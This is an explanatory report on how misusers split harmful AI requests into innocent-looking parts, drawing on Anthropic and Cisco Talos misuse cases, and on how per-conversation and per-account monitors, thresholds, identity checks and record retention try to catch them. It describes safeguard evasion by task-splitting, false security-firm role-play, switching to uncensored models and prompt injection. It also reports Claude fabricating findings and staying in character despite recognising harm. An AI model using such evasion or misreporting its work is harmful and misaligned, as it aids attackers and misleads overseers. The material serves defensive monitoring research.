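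The clearest early case of deliberate splitting is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude both to coordinate the work and to carry out the separate tasks, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

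Besides splitting up its tasks, the group falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing defences. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to persuading Claude, so it's impossible to tell from the case how far the group would have got by splitting alone. The volume of activity eventually led to the group's detection, although the individual tasks had not.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data, for example by claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The group had to check Claude's results carefully, as an honest coordinator would.

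Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes an Iranian actor who used free accounts to develop malicious software and fake login pages. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent once the actor broke the work into smaller sessions. The case comes close to a real-world comparison of whole and split requests, though Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split work, so the size of the difference is unknown.

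Four groups developing conventional weapons in China, Russia and Yemen also spread their work over many sessions to conceal its purpose. The group in Yemen was developing guided rockets and missiles. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why.

That failure supports the objection that a model's answers are only part of a real operation. The weapons groups already had expertise and hardware, and Anthropic has no evidence that the group in Yemen deployed a working weapon. But the return to Claude shows the objection's limits, because a model that helps diagnose a failed test can make the next physical step easier.

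Some harmful projects consist of ordinary requests from the start. A user who claimed to be a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau had Claude prepare commercial paperwork. Anthropic believes the paperwork was for getting goods to Russian government and defence customers despite European trade controls. It says such activity is particularly hard to identify because each request seems mundane.

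A Chinese app studio divided its work among several companies' models. It advertised its dating apps as fully human, but Claude wrote the messages for more than 4,700 invented people, who talked to at least 25,000 users over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation showed how the studio made money from the deception. In a few conversations, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character. So seeing more of the operation would not always have been enough to make Claude refuse.

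Anthropic also discusses uplift in these cases, but it compares harm with AI to harm without any AI. This gives a larger uplift than a comparison with the next-best model would. For example, one platform for life-science researchers sent a competitor's model the requests that Claude would refuse. If the competitor's answer was nearly as good, an answer from Claude would have added little to the research.

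These reports can't establish how common or successful splitting is. Anthropic chose the September cases because they were notable and says they "aren't typical misuse". Anthropic's broader analysis covers 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, but the company's own automated safeguards and investigators found those accounts. Users who split their work well enough to escape notice would be missing from both. The September cases also involved older or less powerful Claude models, except for one attempt to copy a model's abilities, so they reveal little about how the more heavily guarded Fable models perform.

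### Logs that hackers left behind

Evidence from outside the AI companies is useful because it doesn't depend on their detection systems. In August 2026 Talos, Cisco's security research group, published a study of records that AI tools had left on hackers' machines. The hackers had accidentally exposed these records online, according to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), so the sample over-represents careless hackers, who may differ from those an AI company catches.

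Cisco Talos's *Keep going bro, you've got this* describes splitting work across sessions and files as an effective way past safeguards. Splitting was one of several simple methods, and claiming to own the systems in question was among the most common. *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks* (Mascellino, 2026) gives splitting more prominence than Talos does. Talos's general findings don't include a success rate for each method, so they don't show which one mattered most.

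Mascellino's clearest example is Hephaestus, a hacking toolkit that the firm Oasis Security analysed. It had more than a dozen agents with different roles. No agent had the full objective, and no single task looked like a complete attack.

Refusals sometimes came too late to help. One inexperienced hacker got a model to build a tool for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object as the purpose became clearer, but it had already supplied the basic functions. Split requests pose a similar problem, because if a safeguard recognises the whole task only near the end, the user already has the earlier answers.

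Talos found that people's existing skill largely determined what they achieved with AI. Novices could make working malicious software but struggled to improve it, while experts built far more capable systems. A test that gives every misuser the same fixed procedure will miss this variation, so it may overstate what a novice could do with the answers and understate what an expert could.

A guarded model can provide no uplift when an uncensored model can do the same task. In one case in the logs, a model refused a hacker's request, and the hacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task. Yet Axios reports that the hackers mostly used closed models, whose developers control access to them. This suggests that the hackers often found closed models worth the effort of getting past the safeguards, although they may simply have found them more convenient.

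## What a monitor of many requests has to do

Anthropic detected an espionage group in 2025 from the volume of its activity, after the group's individual tasks had passed as legitimate work. A monitor for split tasks would be designed to detect patterns like this. Its designers have to decide what data it receives, what it keeps, how often it evaluates that data, whether it evaluates words or actions, where to set the threshold for a flag, and what happens after one. Each choice affects how much misuse the monitor catches and how many honest users it flags by mistake.

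### What it sees

The narrowest kind of monitor reads one request at a time. Brown and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, a model trained to label text as safe or unsafe, as a monitor of this kind. They gave it pieces of biology questions that guarded models refuse, mixed with pieces of similar questions that guarded models answer. It could barely tell the two sets apart, with an AUC of 0.60.

AUC, or "area under the curve", is the chance that a monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful case a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose two harmful users score 9 and 6, and three harmless users score 7, 3 and 1. The harmful user scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a harmful and a harmless user, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1. AUC doesn't depend on where the operator sets the threshold or on how rare misuse is,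 so it is useful for comparing monitors but a poor guide to how well one would work in practice.

Brown and colleagues then trained Llama Guard on a fifth of the requests from the same experiment, and its AUC rose to 0.76. For ordinary jailbreaks, the trained version reached 0.89. Few providers would have such a good sample of an attacker's requests in advance, so 0.76 is probably higher than most would achieve in practice.

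Chen, Joshi and colleagues, in *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, proposed a monitor that rereads all of the user's requests in a conversation each time a new one arrives. It estimates the probability that the requests serve a harmful goal and stops the conversation once the estimate passes a threshold. They tested it on DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks covering agents, image generation and question answering. Without a monitor, split versions of the tasks succeeded against GPT-4o 87 per cent of the time on average.

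The version of the paper presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, reports a defence success rate of 93 per cent for the best monitor, and Chen and colleagues call the problem "surprisingly easy". The monitor, a small model with a carefully written prompt, beat the newer Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini while cutting costs by 90 per cent and delay by half.

The 93 per cent figure doesn't measure how many harmless conversations the monitor would stop. The scoring also gives a monitor full credit for a flag at any point up to the request that makes the harmful goal achievable, even if it flags the first request in the conversation.

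Three Oxford researchers later tested the same prompts under stricter conditions. Their paper, *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, compares 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of an AI agent at work. The main test let a monitor flag at most 10 per cent of harmless conversations. With Google's Gemma 4 as the monitoring model, five of the nine prompts from Chen and colleagues caught 93 to 95 per cent of the harmful split tasks within that limit. The other four couldn't meet the limit at any setting, because they gave their highest suspicion score to 10 to 31 per cent of harmless conversations.

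The Oxford researchers also confirmed that context helps. On all nine models they tested both ways, a monitor that read the whole conversation had an AUC 0.03 to 0.09 higher than one that read only the latest message. However, they built their split tasks from DecomposedHarm, so this new evidence about monitors doesn't come from a new set of tasks.

### What it remembers

A monitor that reads only one conversation starts over when the user opens another. To follow a user for months, a monitor needs a record of earlier conversations, and it usually can't reread the whole record each time.

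The simplest memory holds the user's last few dozen requests. Brown and colleagues found that this works when a large share of them are harmful, but a busy user's ordinary requests soon push the older ones out. They therefore built a per-user monitor that keeps the most suspicious requests instead of the most recent:

1. The trained Llama Guard scores each new request on its own.
2. The system keeps the user's 30 highest-scoring requests, from any session.
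3. A second model reads those 30 together and decides whether the user is harmful.
4. If it decides that the user is harmful, the system refuses the user's later requests.

Brown and colleagues tested this on simulated users with 10 to 400 past requests. When the second model was Llama-3-70B, AUC rose from 0.71 for single requests to 0.86 for users. With the much smaller Llama Guard, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. The larger model was better at finding a pattern in 30 requests, even though it was worse at judging single ones.

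An AUC of 0.86 still leaves many wrong flags. When Brown and colleagues set the monitor to catch 90 per cent of the harmful cases, between 13 and 19 per cent of its flags were right. The per-user monitor still did much better than the one that judged single requests. When one in 100 of a harmful user's requests was harmful, 13 per cent of the per-user monitor's flags were right, compared with 1.5 per cent for the single-request monitor.

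A ranked memory is particularly weak against split tasks because it keeps the requests that look worst on their own, and the parts of a well-split task look harmless individually. In the payroll example, the employee made two unremarkable requests, first for an office's total pay and then for the total without the manager. If she had also asked 30 slightly odd questions about something else, the system would have discarded both pay requests.

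Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, try to solve this with a checklist. For each kind of harm, experts list the components someone would need. After each session, a model reads only the AI's answers and ticks off any components they supplied. The ticks stay on the user's record permanently, and the system flags the user once the record contains a large enough share of any list. A list for the manager's salary would have two items, the total with the manager and the total without, and it wouldn't matter if the employee asked for them three months apart.

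Isak and Dressman compared this with two other monitors that used the same model as judge. One looked at each session alone. The other kept the 20 messages most similar to descriptions of known harms. The test had 336 cases, and the harmless ones were public ChatGPT conversations and failed attempts at misuse. If half of the cases were harmful, the published percentages work out at these counts:

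| What the monitor keeps | Harmful cases caught, of 168 | Harmless cases flagged, of 168 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing between sessions | 75 (45%) | 3 |
| The 20 most suspicious messages | 121 (72%) | 7 |
| A checklist of components | 126 (75%) | 6 |

Having some memory clearly matters, but on this evidence the kind of memory matters much less, since the checklist caught only five more cases. The checklist coped better with repetitive histories because a second copy of a component adds nothing to it, while copies of one message can fill all 20 places in a ranked memory. With the heaviest repetition, the share of harmful cases caught fell from 59 to 43 per cent for the ranked memory and from 73 to 66 per cent for the checklist, though the figures at intermediate levels of repetition went up and down.

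A checklist can find only the harms that someone has already broken into components, and Isak and Dressman tested it on just two kinds of harm. It ignores users' purposes by design, because those are easier to disguise than the information users received. As a result, the accountant who needs both payroll totals for an annual report gets the same two ticks as the nosy employee, and someone still has to find out why each of them wanted the totals.

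Both monitors with memory assume that all of a user's requests come from one account that the provider can recognise.

### How often it judges

A monitor can judge each message as it arrives, each session when it ends, or each account once a month. More frequent checks find misuse sooner but cost more. Suppose a conversation has 30 messages, about the average for harmful split tasks in the Oxford benchmark, and all are the same length. A monitor that rereads the whole conversation after each new message reads 465 messages in total (1 + 2 + … + 30), compared with 30 if it reads each message only once.

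Longer reasoning also costs more, and it doesn't reliably help. The Oxford researchers asked monitors to reason step by step before giving a score. Gemma 4 then produced 49 to 80 times as much output, and its AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.04. Qwen3.6, a Chinese open-weight model, produced 38 to 113 times as much output, and its AUC fell slightly. An operator with a fixed budget would probably do better to show a cheap monitor more of the conversation.

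Every extra judgement is also another chance to be wrong. If a monitor checks each account once a month and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless accounts each time, it will flag 11 per cent of them at least once in a year, assuming its errors are independent. In practice, it would probably flag some of the same people repeatedly, such as biology students and security testers. Fewer accounts would then be flagged over the year, but those users would be much worse off.

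### The harm window

Most tests of monitors measure only whether a flag appeared. The Oxford researchers also checked whether the flag appeared at a useful time, meaning after the agent had started to do harm but before it had finished.

Suppose a jealous colleague uses an AI agent to ruin the surprise retirement party. In message 4, the agent looks up the retiring colleague's email address. In message 9, it writes that it will open the office manager's private folder, which it has no right to read. In message 20, it writes that it will send the party plans to the retiring colleague, and in message 21 it sends them.

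The *harm window* starts when the agent first commits to anything harmful and ends with the action that carries out the overall goal, so here it is messages 9 to 21. The monitor gets credit only if its first flag falls inside the window. A flag at message 4 is too early because looking up an address harms nobody, and by message 22 the surprise is already ruined. In the benchmark's split tasks, the typical window was 10 messages long.

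These are the results for five of the monitors, all using Gemma 4. Each could flag at most 10 per cent of harmless conversations:

| What the monitor reads | What it judges | AUC | Harmful tasks caught | First flag in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's latest message | The agent's action | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation | The purpose of the tasks together | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
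| The whole conversation | The agent's latest action | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Quotations that another model call picked from the conversation | How suspicious the agent's behaviour is | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |
| User requests and tool results, with a prompt from Chen and colleagues | The chance of a harmful goal | 0.95 | 94% | 14% |

The best monitor caught 93 per cent of the harmful tasks, but its first flag fell inside the window only half the time. With Qwen3.6, the best figure was 54 per cent. These results are optimistic because the researchers chose each threshold using the same transcripts they tested it on. When they set the thresholds on separate harmless conversations, the best figures fell to 38 per cent for Gemma 4 and 40 per cent for Qwen3.6.

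Almost all of the badly timed flags were early. Under the stricter method, the monitor that read quotations flagged 52 per cent of the harmful tasks too early, 38 per cent inside the window and 2 per cent too late. It missed the remaining 8 per cent.

An early flag can be reasonable. Of the 21 the researchers examined, 18 were on preparation for the harmful act, which their definition of the window deliberately leaves out. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the window should have started sooner. The remaining one was a clear mistake.

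The start of the window is also uncertain. The researchers had Claude Opus 5 mark it, and a model from another company chose the same message in 27 of the 40 transcripts they gave it. If the window started four messages earlier, the best monitor's score would rise from 50 to 63 per cent.

How much early flags matter depends on what the provider does with them. If a flag only starts a closer check, an early one has little downside and leaves more time to prevent the harm. If a flag cuts the user off, the provider would be acting on behaviour that many honest people share, such as looking up a colleague's email address before a retirement party. A user blocked at message 4 would have good reason to complain.

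The harm window works better for agents than for questions. In the payroll example, neither answer is harmful by itself, so no first harmful action starts the window. A monitor would have to step in before the second total is given, so it would need a record of the first.

### Words or actions

A monitor can judge what people ask for or what the AI does. The Oxford benchmark tests this choice with prompt injection as well as split tasks. Each of its 2,828 injection transcripts has an instruction hidden in something the agent reads. The agent obeys the instruction in the harmful transcripts and ignores it in the harmless ones.

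A monitor that read the whole conversation and judged the purpose of the tasks had an AUC of 0.52 on these transcripts, hardly better than guessing. The transcripts contained the same kind of suspicious text whether or not the agent had obeyed. When the researchers had the monitor judge the agent's latest action instead, AUC rose to 0.99. The same change lowered AUC on split tasks by less than 0.01. A provider that faces both threats should therefore have its monitor judge actions.

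Refusals are another problem for a monitor that judges words. The researchers copied 548 of the harmful conversations up to a certain point, then had the agent refuse to go on. When the agent refused at its first harmful step, it had done nothing harmful, so they counted any flag as a mistake.

Monitors that judged purpose flagged 82 to 99 per cent of these copies with nearly every model tested. They typically gave the refusal a suspicion score of 8 or 9 out of 10. When an agent declined a task because it looked like fraud, these monitors treated the agent's use of the word "fraud" as further evidence against the conversation. Monitors that judged actions almost never flagged the refusal, but with most models they still flagged 28 to 48 per cent of the copies because of what came before the refusal. Their thresholds were supposed to limit wrong flags to 10 per cent.

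These flags use up reviewers' limited time without stopping any misuse. If reviewers can read 100 conversations a day and 40 of them ended in a refusal, they have 60 left for cases in which the AI helped.

A refused request can still be evidence about the person who made it. Claude refused most of the openly malicious requests from the Iranian actor in Anthropic's report, so a monitor that discarded refused requests would have lost most of the evidence. It makes sense to keep one record for deciding whether to interrupt a conversation and another for judging the account. A refusal is a reason not to interrupt, since the harm has already been avoided, but it can count towards a later judgement of the account. It should count for little on its own, because models also refuse honest users by mistake.

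### Where to set the threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and the operator sets the threshold at which it counts as a flag. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more honest users. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple way to choose a threshold that keeps false alarms below a target.

The operator collects *n* conversations known to be harmless and picks the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

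(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ ε

where *k* is the number of those conversations that the monitor would flag and ε is the highest acceptable false-positive rate. With 199 harmless conversations and a target of 5 per cent, *k* can be at most 9. A conversation counts as flagged if the monitor raises an alarm at any point in it, so the method already allows for repeated checks.

The false-positive rate will then stay within the target on average, provided that future harmless conversations resemble the ones in the sample. Unusual behavior by an attacker doesn't affect this guarantee, because the guarantee covers only harmless users. If a new product or a new group of customers changes what harmless conversations look like, the guarantee no longer holds and the operator has to collect a fresh sample.

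The method doesn't guarantee any level of detection, because a well-chosen threshold can't make up for poor scores. When Schirmer and colleagues applied it to two sets of harmful exchanges, false alarms stayed within the target on both. The monitor caught nearly all the harmful cases in one set, where the scores came from a model trained for that job, but fewer than 80 per cent in the other, where they came from a general safety classifier.

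Some monitors can't meet a strict limit on false alarms. When a monitor gives its highest score to 5 per cent of harmless conversations, no threshold can separate those conversations from the worst misuse, so the operator has to flag at least 5 per cent of harmless users or nobody. The Oxford researchers chose a limit of 10 per cent partly for this reason. At 2 per cent, only one of the six main combinations of monitor and threat had a usable threshold with Gemma 4.

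Coarse scores also limit the choice of threshold. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave only whole numbers from 1 to 10, so there was no setting between 9 and 10. In a smaller test, a threshold of 9 flagged about 14 per cent of harmless conversations. A threshold of 10 flagged none of them but caught only 55 per cent of the harmful tasks.

### A million accounts

On a large service, a monitor with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent would produce far more false flags than correct ones. Few of the monitors in these studies could reach even that rate while catching most misuse.

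Suppose a provider has 1,000,000 accounts and people are misusing 100 of them. A monitor catches 90 per cent of the misused accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It correctly flags 90 accounts and wrongly flags 9,999 (1 per cent of the other 999,900). Only about 1 in 112 flagged accounts is being misused, and the monitor misses 10 misused accounts.

The monitor's flag provides some evidence of misuse. Before the flag, the odds that an account was misused were about 1 to 10,000, and the flag raises them to about 1 to 111. The odds are still low after this 90-fold increase because misuse is so rare.

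| Harmless accounts flagged | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 99,990 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | about 100 | 47% |

The table assumes that the monitor catches 90 accounts at every threshold, but a stricter threshold would catch fewer. The lower rows also require many accounts known to be harmless. To set a target of 0.01 per cent with the method of Schirmer and colleagues, an operator needs at least 9,999 of them, and with exactly that number the threshold must be strict enough that the monitor flags none.

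Balanced tests can be very misleading here. In the test by Isak and Dressman, about 95 per cent of the checklist's flags were correct, because half of the cases were harmful. If the same monitor made errors at the same rates on the million accounts, it would catch 75 of the misused ones and wrongly flag about 36,000 others, so around 0.2 per cent of its flags would be correct. For this reason, the Oxford researchers avoid measures that depend on the share of harmful cases.

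These figures depend on the guess that one account in 10,000 is misused. If the true rate were one in 100, the monitor with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would produce 9,000 correct flags and 9,900 wrong ones. A provider can estimate the true rate by checking a random sample of accounts, including ones that no monitor has flagged, but it would need a very large sample to find misuse as rare as one in 10,000.

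### What follows a flag

Schirmer and colleagues mention that an alarm could stop the model's answer, pass the case to a stronger checker, or send it to a person for review. The million accounts give an idea of when each would be sensible.

Blocking every flagged account would cut off 9,999 honest users to stop 90 misusers. This is worthwhile only if stopping a misuser prevents, on average, more than 111 times the harm that blocking an honest user causes. It clearly isn't worthwhile for spam or petty fraud, but it could be for help with a weapon that might kill thousands of people, if the model provides real uplift. A provider can therefore reasonably block on weak evidence in a few dangerous subjects and require much stronger evidence everywhere else.

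Human review avoids most wrongful blocks but is slow. At ten minutes per account, reviewing 10,089 flagged accounts would take nearly 1,700 hours, roughly a year for one full-time reviewer. Reviewers would also find about 111 innocent accounts for every guilty one. It's hard to stay alert when almost every flag is false, so they could easily become as inattentive as the Claude Code users who approved nearly every permission request.

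A second automatic check can reduce the number of flagged accounts before reviewers read them. If it also catches 90 per cent of the misused accounts it receives and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, it would leave 81 misused accounts and about 100 harmless ones, which reviewers could read in 30 hours.

That calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, which is unlikely. If the first check flags a toxicologist's questions, the second probably will too. If the second check wrongly flags 20 per cent of the harmless accounts that reach it, it passes on about 2,000 of them, and the reviewers need nearly 350 hours. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models often make the same errors, especially models from the same company. The second check should therefore use different evidence, such as how the user paid or whether they have explained the project, and not just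 have another model read the same requests.

The checks also reduce how much misuse the system catches. After two stages, the system has missed 19 of the 100 misused accounts, and a third stage would miss more.

A provider can respond in steps, so that the consequences for the user grow with the evidence:

| Evidence | Chance that the account is misused | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| One flag | About 1% | Run a second check and keep a closer watch |
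| Two flags | Between 4% and 45% in the examples above | Limit risky subjects, ask about the purpose and send the account to a reviewer |
| A reviewer's confirmation | High, if reviewers are careful | Close the account |

The early steps should inconvenience honest users very little. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5 already work somewhat like this within a conversation. When one triggers, a different model answers and the user can carry on. A user who asks for help with a sensitive subject might get a general answer straight away and a detailed one after explaining the project. The accountant could explain the annual report in a sentence, but the nosy employee could make up the same explanation, so an explanation is useful mainly when the provider can check it.

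Responding in steps is slower than blocking, and a user who is splitting a task needs only a few more answers to finish it. The provider can reduce this risk by delaying answers that would complete a known harm while it checks, and answering everything else. In the payroll example, the firm would delay the second total and let the employee continue with the rest of her work. It can do this only if the monitor has detected what the two totals would reveal together.

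## When related requests cannot be linked

The payroll firm can withhold the second total only if it knows the requester already has the first. If two employees each ask for one total and then compare them, neither account looks unusual.

The firm lacks *linkage*, which is evidence that separate requests come from or serve the same party. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, by Bowen Sun and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University, examines how much a provider can achieve without it. In the paper, a *linkable group* is a set of requests that the service can connect, for example because they came from one account, whereas an *access coalition* is a party that can pool all the answers it receives.

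A family of five who share an account but never discuss their questions are one linkable group and five coalitions. The two employees have separate accounts, so they are two linkable groups, but they form one coalition. A monitor can only add up requests by linkable group, while the harm depends on what each coalition has obtained.

### Two worlds with the same records

Suppose that on Monday one account asks for the office's total pay, and on Tuesday another asks for the total without the manager's. The accounts might belong to an accountant and a union representative who have never met, or to two friends who subtract one figure from the other to learn the manager's salary. The firm's records would be identical in either case, down to the wording and timing of each request.

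A rule that uses only those records has to treat the two worlds alike. If it allows both requests, the friends learn the salary. If it blocks Tuesday's request, it also blocks the union representative, who has done nothing wrong. Leaving some decisions to chance doesn't help, because the odds would be the same in both worlds.

More sophisticated analysis doesn't help either. Sun and colleagues prove that anything the service computes from its records would also be identical in the two worlds, including draft answers, summaries, suspicion scores and readings of the model's internal activations.

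Real records often contain clues, such as two accounts that use the same odd phrase within a minute of each other. The proof allows the service to use every such clue, so it matters only for related requests that the clues don't link. Nobody outside the AI companies can say how common those requests are, because public data doesn't show who shares answers with whom.

### The price of protection

The same paper works out how much misuse a provider must accept if it wants to limit wrongful blocking. It calls each thing a task needs from the service an *operation*. Learning the manager's salary takes two operations, one for each total.

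Suppose twenty honest people want the total with the manager and five want the total without. The firm can't tell which requests come from the friends, so to be sure of protecting the salary, it has to withhold one of the totals from everyone. Withholding the total without the manager turns away fewer honest people. If the firm is willing to refuse only one honest request on average, it can withhold that total with a probability of one in five, and the friends learn the salary the other four times in five.

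In general, the attack's success rate is at least

1 − *B* / *D*

where *B* is the expected number of harmless requests that the provider blocks and *D* is the number that full protection would block. If the provider has several tasks to protect, *D* adds up the cheapest operation to refuse in each one, and the success rate is for whichever task the provider protects worst.

The result depends on three main assumptions:

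- Nothing the provider can observe distinguishes the misuser's request from harmless requests for the same operation.
- The misuser makes one attempt at each operation and has no other way to complete the task.
- Each request counts towards only one protected task.

The provider would do better than the formula predicts if several tasks required the same operation, because a single refusal could block them all. It does worse if the misuser can try more than once.

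The researchers illustrate the formula with 91 tasks that need 365 operations in total, each with one harmless counterpart. Stopping every task means blocking one operation per task, which also blocks 91 of the 365 harmless requests, or about 25 per cent. A provider that refuses to block more than 1 per cent of harmless requests can block only 3.65 on average, so the attack still succeeds on at least 96 per cent of the tasks.

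*D* depends on the part of each task that honest people want least. If hardly anyone has an honest use for that part, the provider can protect the whole task by guarding it, with little burden on honest users. Quist's keystone principle recommends much the same for secrets. The burden is very large when honest people want every part every day.

### Ten policies

Sun and colleagues then tested ten policies, including no defence, using the 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same operations. The tasks were programming jobs that language models refuse when someone requests the whole job at once. A policy was allowed to block at most 1 per cent of these harmless requests and 0.5 per cent of unrelated requests. Under the paper's full conditions, no policy both stayed within these limits and reliably reduced successful attacks.

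The table compares some of these policies with a hypothetical one that has information about where the answers go. The results are for tasks held back for the final test, with one attempt at each operation.

| What the policy uses | Attacks that succeed | Harmless requests for the same operations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% |
| The text of related past requests | 97.6% | 0.6% |
| A perfect list of what each request supplies, added up across all accounts | 0% | 22.3% |
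| The same perfect list, added up for each account | 100% | 0% |
| Knowledge of who receives each answer | 0% | 0% |

The policy in the second row was the best realistic one within the limits. It adapts a monitor by Chen, Joshi and colleagues that did well when it could read a whole conversation. Even a perfect list of what each request supplies doesn't solve the problem. A policy that adds up requests across all accounts treats unrelated users as if they were working together and blocks more than a fifth of the harmless requests, while one that adds them up separately for each account never has all the parts of a task.

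The realistic policies failed mostly because they could not link related requests. Many of them identified the relevant requests well, and five of eight scoring methods separated requests that supplied part of a protected task from unrelated ones with an AUC of about 0.97 or more. But no policy within the limits reliably blocked the misuser's requests more often than harmless requests for the same thing.

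In an easier check, two policies stopped more than nine in ten attacks within the limits, but they lost almost all of that advantage once the test allowed a second attempt. The main test used artificial tasks, and the researchers kept only those in which every operation had at least ten harmless counterparts. A task would be easier to protect if it had one part that few honest people want.

### Verified identity

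An identity check adds evidence that isn't in the requests themselves. It can show that several accounts belong to one person and make honest users easier to recognise. Full protection blocked 17.5 per cent of the 11,393 harmless requests when each honest job came from an unfamiliar account, but only about 0.8 per cent when honest requests for an operation kept coming from the same recognisable account, because the provider could limit its suspicion to newcomers. Those figures again assume a single attempt. They also assume that the misuser is always a newcomer, so the advantage lasts only if an established account is hard to get.

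Some policy researchers have proposed that cloud companies check the identity of customers who rent enough computing power to train advanced models. These customers are usually large, easy to identify and committed to long jobs, according to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI systems in use. People who use a finished model instead send huge numbers of small requests, and programs write many of them.

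Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may have to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities or as part of routine checks. An individual needs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card, and may also have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Persona, an outside company, holds the documents and selfies, and Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal.

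Anthropic says it doesn't use the documents to train models and collects as little as it can, but users still have to trust Persona with a copy of their passport. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about a few vendors accumulating such sensitive data. The rules also exclude some honest people. Anthropic doesn't accept scans, digital IDs, student cards or temporary paper documents, so a student without a passport or driving licence may be unable to pass.

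A passport check can link one person's accounts to each other, but it can't link the accounts of two friends, who can both pass honestly. It also identifies only the provider's direct customer. Ansari notes that the company that trains a model, the company that offers it to the public and the person who types a question are often three different parties. If an accounting firm builds a chatbot on Claude, Anthropic can verify the firm without learning anything about its clients.

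### Permission for sensitive uses

A provider can ask for more evidence only when someone wants a risky capability, instead of checking everyone. This follows the logic of *D*, since a check on the part that few honest people need inconveniences few of them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for giving cyber defenders better AI than attackers, describes three steps. First, a defender applies and explains the intended use. Next, the developer or a third party checks the organisation and perhaps its staff. Approved users then prove who they are each time they log in. For the riskiest models, they might have to use a secure terminal in a controlled building.

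OpenAI does something similar in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that access "should scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Individual members must pass an identity check that includes government ID, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. According to OpenAI's help pages, they also need a paid plan and a physical security key, and they may work only on systems that they own or have permission to test. Members without a key have only ordinary access to ChatGPT.

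The physical key makes it harder for a thief to use a trusted member's account. It can't stop the member from passing on answers, so the provider relies on the member's honesty and on what the member stands to lose. A security firm with a contract and a reputation has much more to lose than someone with a free account.

Anthropic limits its Mythos models to approved partners, so both companies now decide who counts as a legitimate defender. Established firms can supply references and a registration number more easily than an independent researcher or a start-up in a country where the provider has no staff. If the best tools go mainly to firms that already have a good reputation, newer competitors will struggle to build one. A provider that sells its own security products would also decide which of its rivals get access. *Asymmetry by Design* allows for an independent body to make these decisions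 instead.

Requiring permission works only for requests that a provider can recognise as sensitive. The procurement paperwork in Anthropic's misuse reports would not have looked sensitive, and a provider can't ask office workers to explain every invoice.

### Keeping records

Even a provider that is good at linking requests can't link two of them if it has deleted one. Many business customers have had an arrangement called *zero data retention*, under which the provider keeps neither their requests nor the answers. In June 2026 Anthropic ended this arrangement for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period, on the grounds that some attacks can be detected only by examining many requests together.

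Automated systems review the records. By default, no employee can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can see conversations that the systems flag. Each time a reviewer does so, it is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't change. After 30 days the company deletes everything except flagged material and whatever the law requires it to keep.

Keeping records for thirty days is a compromise. If the two friends ask for their totals three months apart, the record of the first request will be gone before the second arrives. A provider could instead delete the text and keep a short note of what each answer supplied, as in Isak and Dressman's checklist, but a note that someone asked about a rare disease could be as sensitive as the question itself.

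Some business customers objected to the change. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported in September that companies had found it hard to use the models with sensitive information. Security officers from large American banks spent months working with Anthropic on "who holds the data, who holds the keys", according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. The new arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, lets a customer keep the records in its own cloud storage under its own encryption keys, while automated monitoring continues.

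The change is smaller than Willing's title suggests. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which lists models up to November 2026, still gives 30-day retention as the default. Eligible customers can use the Fable models without retention for internal work, but only for a limited time while Anthropic introduces the new system. Filters that screen requests as they arrive still apply to these customers.

OpenAI previewed a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in August. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes how automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays in storage that the customer controls. In another version, OpenAI stores the content but only the customer has the keys. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI learns the type of activity and its severity, but its staff can't read the conversation unless the customer chooses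 to share it, for example to appeal.

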